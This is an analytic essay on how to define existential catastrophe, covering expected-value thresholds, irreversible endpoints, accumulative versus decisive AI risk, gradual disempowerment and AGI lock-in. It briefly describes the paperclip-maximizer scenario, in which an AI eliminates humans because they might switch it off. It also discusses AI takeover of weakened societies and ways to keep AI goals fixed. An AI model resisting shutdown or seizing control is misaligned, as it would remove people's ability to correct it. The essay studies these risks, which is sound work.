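Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Suppose a world government would raise P by 0.01 but permanently lower K from 100 to 95. The lower risk adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the lasting damage subtracts 5, for a net loss of 4. Bostrom's maxipok rule still favours the world government, because a 5 percent loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who follows the rule would therefore ignore a permanent loss that outweighs the benefit.

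Bostrom himself has said that the concept of existential risk is less useful if the value of likely futures varies continuously, and works best if almost all of them are either very good or nearly worthless. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a weaker form of this assumption, that most of the harmful arrangements that could become locked in would leave the future less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise have been. If so, permanent losses of 5 percent would be rare, and a threshold would seldom mislead. Another commenter points out that rival governments might agree to avoid actions that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in.

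These are reasonable defences of the threshold as a rule of thumb, but even if every future were either excellent or nearly worthless, expected value could still fall anywhere in between. In the dictatorship example, the only two outcomes after the takeover are worth 100 and 2, and a 40 percent chance of escape produces a loss of 58.8 in expected value. The choice of α would therefore still matter when deciding what to do, even if it mattered little once the outcome was known.

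### Losing the future and finding out

If an existential catastrophe is a fall in expected value, bad news might seem enough to cause one. Greaves examines this problem in a case called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it within a lifetime. Powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else might find out later.

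Suppose that the public's evidence supports a 40 percent chance of escape. Learning the truth would reduce the expected value of the future from 41.2 to 2. If we update the probabilities on this news, the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe even at α = 0.9. But the takeover had already trapped people, and the discovery only revealed this.

Greaves avoids this result by calculating p_C with counterfactual imaging. For each way the world might be, we ask what would happen if the event occurred, without changing anything that came before. A regime that is already permanent would still be permanent after the public found convincing evidence of this, and a weak regime would still be weak, though the evidence would be misleading. The discovery leaves the chance of escape at 40 percent, so it isn't a catastrophe.

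The verdict on the takeover can depend on how much of the truth we include in its description. If we describe it as the start of a dictatorship that is in fact locked in, the loss is 98. If we describe it only as a takeover and use the public's evidence, the loss is 58.8, which is too small at α = 0.9.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this by using objective probabilities instead of probabilities based on anyone's evidence. A regime's objective chance of lasting forever can be close to 1 even if nobody outside its inner circle suspects it. Greaves takes this option seriously, but it isn't clear which science would supply the probabilities. On a deterministic theory of physics, the actual future always has a probability of 1, so expected value would never change. Political science might do better, since we can make sense of Kennedy's remark that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile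 Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". But the many levels of description between physics and politics may give different chances. Greaves slightly prefers probabilities based on evidence because they avoid this complication.

### Why one might still require permanence

Greaves's condition as stated so far doesn't require a loss to last. In "Short-lived astronomical suffering", a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people this century and torments them all their lives. The victims outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, but they have no descendants. The sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The loss could be as great as that from extinction, so the event meets the condition even though humanity recovers fully.

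Greaves says this case is unrealistic, and that the catastrophes people are concerned about would lower expected welfare for the whole of humanity's future. To focus on those, she prefers a definition that requires a "permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity."

The word "permanent" need not bring back the problem of the escape hatch if we apply it to the fall in expected value and not to the regime. Under one test that Greaves describes, the loss is permanent if, at every later date, the future from then on has lost a large fraction of its expected value. The sadist's crime doesn't meet this test, because the future after 2200 is as good as it would have been without the crime. A dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of escape does meet it if we use the odds at the time of the takeover, because on those odds the expected value of every later period is much lower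 than it would have been.

Greaves adds permanence to the definition in order to direct attention to realistic cases. Her own example shows that a temporary disaster could be just as bad as extinction. She mentions that one could add a condition of irreversibility for the same purpose, though this would make the definition narrower and more complicated. Irreversibility would then help to pick out the worst outcomes we are likely to face, but it wouldn't be what makes them so bad. This is a more modest role than it has in the claim that only irreversible losses are catastrophic.

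### A high risk of an irreversible outcome

In their October 2026 preprint, Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as endpoints that a given course of history either reaches or doesn't. They use probability to express uncertainty about which course history will take, so they count a low chance of recovery as a high risk of an irreversible endpoint, not as irreversibility itself.

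They write the total risk as

P(E) = p_cat × (1 − Q_cat) + P(E and no C)

E means that humanity reaches at least one of the three endpoints. C is a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and p_cat is its probability. Q_cat is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints if that catastrophe happens. The last term covers endpoints that humanity reaches without such a catastrophe, for instance by gradually handing over control until nobody can take it back.

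The preprint is conceptual and contains no estimates of these quantities, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the catastrophe has a 10 percent probability, humanity would avoid every endpoint in 80 percent of such cases, and the chance of reaching an endpoint without a catastrophe is 1 percent. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.03, or 3 percent. A third of that risk comes from endpoints reached without a catastrophe, which an analysis of catastrophes alone would leave out.

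Q_cat is easy to misuse. Suppose that after a catastrophe humanity has a 90 percent chance of avoiding each of the three endpoints. Multiplying these figures gives about a 73 percent chance of avoiding all three, but this is right only if the endpoints are independent. If they tend to happen together, the chance could be as high as 90 percent. If no two of them ever happen together, it is 70 percent.

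Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that Q_cat can fall when the world becomes safer. In the example above, 8 of the 10 percentage points of catastrophe risk are recoverable and 2 are not. Suppose better hospitals and power grids prevent 6 of the recoverable points and half a point of the unrecoverable ones. The risk of an endpoint through catastrophe falls from 2 to 1.5 percent, but Q_cat also drops, from 80 to about 57 percent, because only 2 of the remaining 3.5 points are recoverable. Someone who judged these improvements by Q_cat alone would wrongly conclude that they had made things worse.

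### What the disagreement is about

The two approaches describe the narrow escape hatch differently. For Greaves, the takeover is an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens, and a later escape would be a eucatastrophe. For Sienicki and Sienicki, if the hatch is a realistic way out, the takeover creates a 99 percent risk of permanent disempowerment, an endpoint that humanity never reaches if people escape.

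The two sides could agree about the odds and about how hard to try to prevent the takeover. They disagree about whether a term like "existential catastrophe" should describe humanity's prospects or what has actually happened to it. Greaves also considers a definition of the second kind, on which an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. The takeover would then have about a 99 percent chance of being an existential catastrophe. She regards this definition as reasonable, though it has a strange consequence. Helping someone across the road would count as an existential catastrophe if it changed who was later born and so led, by chance, to a permanent dictatorship a century later.

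Greaves's preferred approach lets people reach a verdict when they need one, because it doesn't depend on events that may be centuries away. It also accounts for how bad the outcome would be. But the verdict depends on contestable value judgements, on the choice of α, and on evidence that may be misleading.

Sienicki and Sienicki's approach makes it harder to declare the future lost based on a pessimistic forecast. This matters because people who believe their situation is hopeless may stop looking for a way out. But it may be impossible to establish that humanity has reached an endpoint until long after anyone could have prevented it. The approach is also vague, because someone has to decide which means of recovery are "realistic", how much capacity is "sufficient" for a viable civilization, and how much influence is "meaningful". These decisions are no less arbitrary than the choice of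 α.

Expected value seems the better guide for deciding which losses to prevent, since it gives proper weight to a loss that is 99 percent likely to be permanent. When describing a loss that has already happened, it is safer to follow Sienicki and Sienicki and call it probably irreversible, with the odds, than to call it irreversible.

### Verdicts on the four test cases

Case A falls far below any plausible threshold. Ten million people die, but almost all of the expected value of humanity's future remains. To count at α = 0.5, the attack would have to halve that value, perhaps by making a war with no survivors more likely than not. Sienicki and Sienicki would also say that humanity has not reached a permanent endpoint.

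Whether the collapse in case B is an existential catastrophe depends on when we ask. Suppose a world that never rebuilds is worth 2, and the evidence at the start of the collapse supports a 95 percent chance of recovery. The loss is about 5, even though nine tenths of humanity have died. If the evidence supports a 30 percent chance, the loss is 68.6 and the collapse is an existential catastrophe at α = 0.5. The recovery 500 years later would then be a eucatastrophe, and wouldn't show that the earlier verdict was mistaken. On Sienicki and Sienicki's approach, the collapse was never irreversible, and four centuries without recovery would not have proved that it was.

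Case C divides the two approaches most sharply. There is no chance of escape, so in Greaves's terms the verdict depends on how good life is under rulers whom nobody can replace. If such a future is worth 80, the loss is 20 and the case doesn't count as an existential catastrophe. If it is worth 30, it counts at α = 0.5. These figures should allow for the chance that the rulers will be wrong about something important and nobody will be able to correct them. For Sienicki and Sienicki, case C can still be an existential endpoint if people live comfortably, provided the loss of influence is great enough to curtail humanity's future potential, and judging this involves values. Even at 80, permanently losing a fifth of the future's value would be an enormous loss, which a verdict of "not an existential catastrophe" obscures.

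In case D people could repair their institutions at any time, so expected value depends on how likely they are to do so. Suppose that a future with permanently weak institutions is worth 40, and that the chance of repair falls over five decades to 80, 60, 40, 20 and 10 percent. Expected value then falls from 100 to 88, 76, 64, 52 and 46. Each decade removes less than a fifth of the remaining expected value, so none of them is an existential catastrophe. The loss over all fifty years is 54 percent, which counts at α = 0.5. One version of Greaves's definition, based on objective chances, compares expected value at two dates and so can capture a loss of this kind. At α = 0.9 the case would never count, because the loss would be only 60 percent even if repair became impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki would say that humanity has reached no endpoint as long as repair remains realistic. They would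 place the danger in the last term of their formula, which covers permanent losses that happen without a catastrophe.

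## How accumulated harm could end in collapse

A long decline such as case D could leave a society so fragile that a later shock destroys it, even if the decline itself never becomes irreversible. Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe in this way. On this accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, on which an abrupt, large-scale event drives humanity extinct or causes an unrecoverable decline in its potential.

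Kasirzadeh keeps irreversible collapse as the endpoint and changes only the account of what causes it. Decline matters to her because it makes collapse possible, and she doesn't argue that decline is itself an existential catastrophe. Someone who reserves "catastrophic" for irreversible losses can therefore accept the accumulative hypothesis without changing their definition. She mentions a weaker version about catastrophic rather than existential risk, but doesn't develop it.

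The usual example of the decisive hypothesis is an imaginary superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over the world's resources to make them, and eliminates humans because they might switch it off. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as treating a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". But Bostrom's definition doesn't require suddenness, since it covers permanent stagnation. The decisive hypothesis therefore fits the usual AI scenarios better than it fits the concept of existential catastrophe.

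### From a small fault to a collapse

Kasirzadeh's method comes from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a connected system affect one another. She describes four stages:

- **Perturbation.** Something goes wrong in one place, such as a software bug in one AI system.
- **Propagation.** The effects spread along connections, as when the failure of one power station overloads others.
- **Cascade.** The effects grow as they spread. Errors build on earlier errors, or a feedback loop forms. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
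- **Catastrophic transition.** The system reaches a critical threshold, where one more small disturbance changes the state of the whole.

The two hypotheses differ at every stage.

| Stage | Decisive path | Accumulative path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbation | One superintelligent AI with the wrong goals | Many AI systems, each doing local harm |
| Propagation | Effects reach almost every part of society | Effects spread through particular groups of connected institutions |
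| Cascade | Each gain in resources helps the AI to gain more | Different harms make one another worse, and society loses its ability to correct itself |
| Catastrophic transition | Follows quickly from the AI's actions | Follows when a further shock hits a weakened society |

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a thought experiment set in 2040. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest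 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

Society is still functioning when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the financial markets, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Faults in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organize a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

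On the accumulative hypothesis, a healthier society would have survived the same cyberattack, and preventing this attack would achieve little if the next one could do the same damage. A critic could still call the attack a decisive event and say the two hypotheses are really one. They differ in whether they attribute the collapse to a large shock or a weak society, though most real collapses would probably involve some of each.

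Other writers use "decisive" and "accumulative" differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a collapse "decisive" if it happens when connected systems cross a threshold, and keeps "accumulative" for gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adopts a definition close to Kasirzadeh's, but its example is an economy in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford to live. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) contrasts accumulative risks with existential ones. People who warn of "accumulative risk" may therefore disagree about whether that risk ends in collapse.

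### How slow decline can cause a sudden break

Kasirzadeh mentions catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual changes cause sudden jumps, but doesn't apply it in detail. A simple equation of the kind this theory studies shows how her hypothesis could work. Let x be how well a society functions, and h the support it receives from things like public trust, tax revenue and skilled staff. Over time, x changes at the rate

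dx/dt = h + x − x³

The term x makes the society's condition reinforce itself, because a society that works well can more easily keep working well. The term −x³ keeps x from rising or falling without limit. The scale is arbitrary, so a negative x just means the society functions badly.

The society settles at a value of x where the right side is zero. If h is 0, it can settle at x = 1, where it works well, or at x = −1, where it has collapsed. It could also stay at exactly x = 0, but a slight increase would send it up to 1 and a slight decrease would send it down to −1.

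Suppose h falls slowly. At any resting point, h = x³ − x. For positive x, this expression has a minimum of about −0.385, at x ≈ 0.58. If h falls below that, the functioning state no longer exists and x drops to about −1.15.

| Support h | x while support is falling | x while support is rising again after a collapse | Smallest sudden fall in x that would cause a collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
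| 0.40 | 1.16 | 1.16 | None would |
| 0.20 | 1.09 | −0.88 | 1.30 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | −1.09 | 0.67 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | −1.13 | 0.45 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | −1.15 | 0.11 |
| −0.40 | −1.16 | −1.16 | Collapse happens without a shock |

As h falls from 0.20 to −0.30, x drops by only 28 percent, but the shock needed to cause a collapse shrinks by about two thirds. This is a simple example of the accumulative hypothesis. Anyone who watched only how well the society was functioning would see a mild decline and miss most of the loss of resilience.

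The third column shows hysteresis, the failure of a system to return to its old state when the stress falls back to the level at which the system broke. Suppose a society starts with h at 0.20, and each new use of AI lowers h by 0.01. After 58 uses x is still 0.63, but the 59th causes a collapse. Withdrawing the 59th doesn't reverse the collapse, and withdrawing all 59 only raises x to −0.88, because recovery needs h to rise above +0.385, which is more support than the society had at the start.

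Hysteresis makes recovery difficult but not impossible. The collapse is irreversible only if h can never again rise to the level recovery requires. Society recovers if the survivors can eventually raise h to 0.5, but if they can never raise it above 0.3, recovery would require a large outside push to x. In the model, a push from −0.79 to just above −0.34 would be enough at that level of support.

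The model is an illustration and isn't based on data. There is no measured value of h for any real society, and a real society has many parts that could fail separately. There might also be no threshold. If the equation were dx/dt = h − x, society would follow its support down and back up again, and harm could accumulate for a century without a sudden break or any hysteresis. The accumulative hypothesis therefore needs evidence both that harms add up and that the decline reinforces itself strongly enough to produce a threshold.

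### Why people might not stop the decline

In the model, h falls without any response, but people who saw their society weakening would try to stop the decline. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kasirzadeh for leaving this out of her scenario, in which feedback only makes things worse and society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe is happening, as when a rumour that a bank is failing causes the run that ruins it. A widespread belief that AI was wrecking society could likewise mobilize people against it well before 2040.

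This criticism is mostly fair. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and says that society's ability to correct itself diminishes as harms accumulate, but she says little about why. Jedlička doesn't claim that opposition would make the transition safe, since conflict over AI could cause abrupt disruptions of its own.

A possible explanation comes from *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, an essay about threats that weaken people's ability to respond to them. In its main example, organized criminals gradually take over a city by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police. Each success makes the next one easier, because fewer people are left who could stop them. The essay distinguishes three abilities that a threat can damage:

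- Reasoning, which people need in order to notice the problem and work out what to do.
- Implementation, which means having the resources and skills to act.
- Coordination, which lets people act together even when each of them already understands the problem.

The damage is usually broad. HIV kills people by leaving them defenceless against infections that would otherwise be minor. A society that can no longer coordinate is similarly vulnerable to unrelated threats.

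A spiral also has a point of no return, which typically comes well before the worst outcome. For example, a firm that still has customers and money may already have lost too many key employees to rebuild a healthy culture. In the model, suppose people can restore support only while x is above 0.8, and h otherwise falls by 0.01 a year. They lose their last chance when h reaches about −0.29, while society still works fairly well. The collapse comes about ten years later.

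*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) makes the closely related argument that AI causes several different harms, that these interact and do much more damage together than they would separately, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world at first, that change is slow enough for people to keep up, and that nobody builds an AI like the paperclip maximizer, so the argument doesn't depend on the usual decisive scenario.

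Bales explains the interaction in the second step by describing four ways in which AI could weaken society's ability to respond:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, as frustrated people who want to join the elite try to overthrow it instead.
- Frequent emergencies could use up money, staff and attention. In Britain, Covid at its peaks left the health system with little spare capacity.
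- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and so have less reason to use their power to fix the problem.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong.

Bales and Kasirzadeh agree on much of the process but not on where it leads. Bales describes three main routes to catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, a gradual transfer of control to AI systems, and an AI takeover that a weakened society can't resist. None of them requires civilization to collapse, and some governments might become stronger. Accumulated harm could therefore do irreversible damage without crossing the kind of threshold Kasirzadeh describes. Bales mentions only in passing that a weaker society would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or nuclear war.

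None of these arguments shows that the damage would outpace efforts to repair it. Bales deliberately focuses on how things might go wrong and sets aside possibilities such as AI helping cyber defenders more than attackers. The essay on spirals has, by its own account, no tight argument for its claim that most existential risks work this way. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't make either hypothesis likely.

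### Would a global collapse be unrecoverable?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable loss. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilization. Covid began in one region and quickly disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide, and a collapse in one sector or region could spread the same way.

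This reply shows that a modern collapse could be global, but it doesn't establish the accumulative hypothesis's claim that the collapse would be unrecoverable. Much of the disruption Covid caused was temporary, which makes it an awkward example. The scenario for 2040 ends in wars and failing infrastructure, and Kasirzadeh concludes that "the potential for irreversible collapse is a stark reality", but she doesn't explain what would prevent the survivors or their descendants from rebuilding.

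Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from an initial failure to a permanent loss must be justified separately. Even an unprecedented global disaster wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, because people live in many places under different conditions, and some may be able to adapt. By the same reasoning, a collapse is unrecoverable only if no group anywhere can rebuild.

Global scope does matter for outside help. After a local collapse, neighbours can send food, engineers and money, which is the push from outside in the model. If every society collapses at once, nobody is left to send them. Survivors could still rebuild support by themselves, but more slowly. Past societies have sometimes recovered after centuries, so the loss of outside help is a reason to expect a longer recovery, but it doesn't prove that there will be none.

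### Thresholds that nobody has set

The second objection Kasirzadeh considers is that the accumulative model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful, because nobody may be able to track how thousands of small disruptions combine over decades. She replies that complexity is an advantage, because the world is complex and the paperclip story ignores this. Acknowledging the complexity would encourage researchers to build better monitoring and to simulate how the harms interact. Accumulative risks would need a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators track risk across the banking system. For decisive risks, she recommends central controls similar to those on nuclear weapons.

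This is a good defence of the research programme but a weaker one of the hypothesis. A realistic theory is still of little practical use if nobody can measure its quantities. People monitoring a society need to know when it is approaching a critical threshold, but Kasirzadeh doesn't set the thresholds. She suggests basing them on estimates of impact and likelihood, historical precedents and expert opinion, with regular updates, but says that evaluating their values is beyond the scope of her paper. Without a threshold, almost any amount of accumulated harm fits the hypothesis, because if society hasn't collapsed by 2060, a supporter can say that it hasn't yet reached the critical point.

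Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to connect thresholds to the probability of extreme losses. In this toy model a quantity α varies at random. It might stand for the computing power used to train an AI system, or for the strength of attacks on its safeguards. Below a critical value α_c there is no loss. Above it, the system jumps to a new state and causes a loss Y. Perrier's main result is that for large values of y

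Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

where η(y) is a margin that shrinks to zero as y grows. The chance of an enormous loss would then be almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold at all, so people could limit the first by limiting the second.

The proof assumes that the jump becomes infinitely large as α approaches the threshold from above. But in Perrier's own working example, the size of the new state is proportional to √(α − α_c), which is zero at the threshold and grows only beyond it. If the loss is the square of that size, then in suitable units a loss of 5 requires α to be 5 units past the threshold. Suppose α has a 10 percent chance of crossing the threshold, and the distance beyond it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The chance of a loss above 5 is then 0.10 × e⁻⁵, or about 0.07 percent, roughly 1/150 of the chance of crossing.

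Part of the idea still holds, because Perrier also allows for a jump that is merely very large, and the equation for x produces one. As soon as h falls past −0.385, x drops by about 1.73. If we ignore sudden shocks, the probability of a loss of that size is therefore the probability of crossing the threshold. But the formula doesn't cover larger losses or show whether the loss is irreversible, and it is useful only to someone who can measure h and knows where the threshold is.

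### Precaution one step at a time

Unknown thresholds are a problem for the precautionary principle, which says, very roughly, that people should not choose policies with a high enough probability of very serious harm. The philosopher Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to explain why. She is responding to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who ask how humanity might survive powerful AI. One of their answers is that a serious accident might persuade governments to ban such AI.

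Vredenburgh thinks this is plausible for decisive risks but less so for some accumulative ones. Her example is a banking system in which deregulation lets banks hold less and less cash. For a long time, a bank that runs short can borrow from another, so small failures never lead to stricter rules. Once reserves are low enough, the next shock can cause a crisis. In such cases people can't learn from mistakes in the usual way, because the system absorbs and hides the early ones. She recommends testing resilience directly, as central banks do when they calculate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. In the model, this would mean estimating the last column of the table instead of waiting for x to fall.

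Careful reflection may not lead to a ban either, because the precautionary principle doesn't specify whether to judge decisions one at a time or together. Suppose governments forbid anything with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a company wants to deploy an AI system that adds 0.01 percent and has large benefits, the principle allows it. But if companies deploy a thousand such systems and the risks are independent, the total risk is about 9.5 percent, so the principle would forbid the deployments if they were judged together. Vredenburgh adds that decisive risks can build up in the same way if each slightly more advanced system adds a little to the chance of extinction. She doubts that politicians will judge the decisions together, given their record on climate change.

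Cappelen and colleagues agree with her about the politics, and add that a ban in Europe would do little if the United States and China carried on. But they think an ideal use of the principle would require a ban at some point, for two reasons. First, AI becomes harder to remove as society comes to depend on it, so this year's decisions make further development more likely, and a careful decision-maker should count these later effects as part of the risk of acting now. Second, the risk rises every year, so it must eventually exceed whatever level the principle allows, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

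The reply works in principle, and it also applies to thresholds in society. Vredenburgh says that when the limit is vague, one more deployment doesn't seem to make a difference. In the model, 58 uses of AI cause only gradual decline and the 59th causes a collapse. People who knew this would stop well before the 59th. If they knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be at any of the first hundred uses, even the first use would carry a 1 percent chance of collapse, and each further use would carry more.

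But this calculation assumes that a threshold exists within the next hundred steps, which nobody has shown. Someone who thinks society would decline smoothly, or that people would repair the damage as it occurred, could reasonably assign a much lower risk to each step. Vredenburgh's practical worry also remains, because a government that judges each deployment separately will never do the calculation.

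### What accumulation means for the four cases

The attack in case A isn't an existential catastrophe on either of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses, but it could contribute to one. The same attack might cause a brief fall in x in a resilient society and a collapse in a fragile one. The society in case A was resilient enough to recover, but it might not survive a second attack ten years later, especially if the first had exhausted its money and public trust.

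Case B is a collapse that accumulated harm could have caused. But people recover after 500 years, so it isn't the unrecoverable collapse that the accumulative hypothesis describes. Hysteresis helps explain why recovery could take so long. The survivors may need to build up more support than their ancestors had before the collapse, and to do so with nine tenths of the population gone.

Case C falls outside Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis because nothing collapses, even if people lost control of their government through hundreds of small steps. Bales's argument could cover the case, since a permanent concentration of power might prevent a much better future even if life remained tolerable. The accumulative hypothesis would therefore exclude one kind of irreversible loss that accumulated harm could cause.

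The accumulative hypothesis matters most for case D. People can still repair their institutions, but if there is a threshold, each decade of decline reduces the size of the shock that could cause a collapse. Someone who thinks only irreversible losses are catastrophic would then have a strong reason to repair the institutions early, while that is still easy. If there isn't a threshold, the case for early repair depends on the harm the decline does along the way and on the growing difficulty of repair.

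## Irreversible loss of human influence without collapse

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis ends in the collapse of civilization, but a society could instead stay rich and orderly while its people permanently lost the ability to change its course. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that incremental progress in AI could cause this even if no AI system ever seized power.

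### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people only roughly, and that nothing guarantees they will continue to do so. These institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions depend on people. A firm needs workers, a treasury needs taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd. Anyone who can withhold something an institution needs has some influence over it, even without a vote. This influence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

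AI could remove the dependence. If machines do the work better and more cheaply, an employer who keeps human staff loses business to one who doesn't. Every firm then has a reason to switch, even if all of them would prefer that nobody had. Kulveit and colleagues trace the effects in three areas:

- In the economy, people lose their wages and also their part in deciding what firms do.
- In the state, a government that gets its revenue from automated industry has less need of its citizens' goodwill, much like one that lives on oil. Automated police and soldiers wouldn't refuse orders or join a revolt.
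- In culture, AI systems produce more of what people read and watch. Ideas used to spread only through people, which limited how much harm an idea could do to those who held it.

Losing human influence in one area makes the losses in other areas worse. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their wealth on lobbying for looser rules, which make them richer. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, such as keeping people on their screens for too long, AI may also be better than people at earning the reward.

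Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which people receive 60. After automation it produces 10,000, of which they receive 200. Their income has more than tripled, but their share has fallen from 60 percent to 2 percent. This is relative disempowerment, because people live well but have little influence over what the economy does. If competition from data centres then raises the price of energy fivefold, people can buy a third less energy than before automation. If the same happens with food and land, the disempowerment becomes absolute, and people can't secure what they need to live.

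*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes that much of the protection against the absolute version would have to come late in the process, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. A guaranteed income would prevent poverty but wouldn't restore people's leverage, since a government that doesn't need its citizens could stop paying.

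Sienicki and Sienicki divide this kind of path into three steps: important decisions pass to AI, human agency erodes, and every realistic means of restoring it is lost. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case for the first two steps and a weaker one for the third, which they call "effectively irreversible". A strike would achieve little against an institution that doesn't need the strikers, but people would still have votes, courts and property for at least part of the path, and it isn't obvious that all of these would fail.

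### What people would lose

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes three forms of disempowerment:

- In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people.
- In incapacitation, AI systems undermine people's power to get the things they want.
- In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future.

Incapacitation, disenfranchisement and coercion can occur separately. If AI-run firms outbid people for energy and food, they incapacitate people without giving anyone orders. A contented population whose AI advisers settle every long-term question is only disenfranchised. A police state run by AI would probably combine all three.

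*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts by defining the control that people could lose. Under its definition, people are in control if they can choose achievable goals that wouldn't come about anyway, and can then reliably achieve them. The definition has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and later reset them. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the paper calls "requisite variety". Finally, the goals of the system's parts must agree well enough with the overall goal.

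Suppose a city lets an AI system run its housing policy. The residents could lose control in any of these four ways:

- A long contract prevents them from changing the policy's aims.
- Their only information about housing comes from the system itself.
- The system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and the committee that oversees it can review 50.
- A landlord's software, which the system relies on, works to raise rents.

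None of this requires superintelligence. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

They also stress that control has levels. A taxi passenger who lets the driver choose the route still decides where to go. Delegation threatens humanity's control only when it reaches the more important goals. By this definition, people have been losing control of various things for centuries, so it is more useful for locating a failure than for establishing that the failure is catastrophic. Whether the failure is irreversible depends on whether people can still repair the part that broke.

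### How an arrangement could last for millions of years

History gives some reason to doubt that any arrangement could last forever. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire about a century. Even people who take lock-in seriously have admitted that the case for it was thin. *Weak point in "most important century"* describes the treatment of lock-in in its author's own series of essays on AI's long-term importance as "pretty hand-wavy".

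*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make extremely stable institutions feasible, but leaves mostly open how likely anyone is to build one. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. To be that stable, an institution would have to do three things.

First, the institution must preserve its goals. Written constitutions are ambiguous about situations their authors never imagined, and nobody can ask the authors what they meant. An institution with AGI could store whole minds that understand its founders' intentions and run one whenever a hard case arose. Storing many copies guards against damage. Suppose each copy of an instruction has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption each year. A single copy has about a 13 percent chance of surviving 200 years intact.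 If the institution keeps eleven copies, compares them every year and restores any that differ from the majority, the chance of losing the instruction within a million years is less than one in 2,000. The copies must be stored far apart so that a single earthquake can't destroy them all.

Second, the institution must keep pursuing its goals. This requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think solving a relatively easy version would be enough, because the institution would need only human-level AI and, if dominant, could ban any rival systems that worked better. But systems might slowly change their values as they learn about the world. To prevent this, the institution could reset its systems often, put fresh copies of the original in charge of hard decisions, and have systems that have learned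 little supervise those that have learned a lot. If all else failed, it could forbid philosophy and halt technological progress.

Third, it must survive. Invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and rebellion have brought down past regimes. A world government has no foreign enemies, AI systems don't age, and an army of loyal machines doesn't mutiny. A natural disaster would have to strike the whole planet to destroy every copy of the AI systems. The main exception would be an encounter with a powerful alien civilization.

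Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about preservation and survival solid, but are less certain that AI systems would keep the right goals. They give at least a 20 percent probability that a society could be made stable for trillions of years, and are more confident that it could be made stable for millions. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. If that is right, the case for lock-in depends much more on overwhelming power and loyal AI systems than on immortal rulers.

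### Getting there in stages

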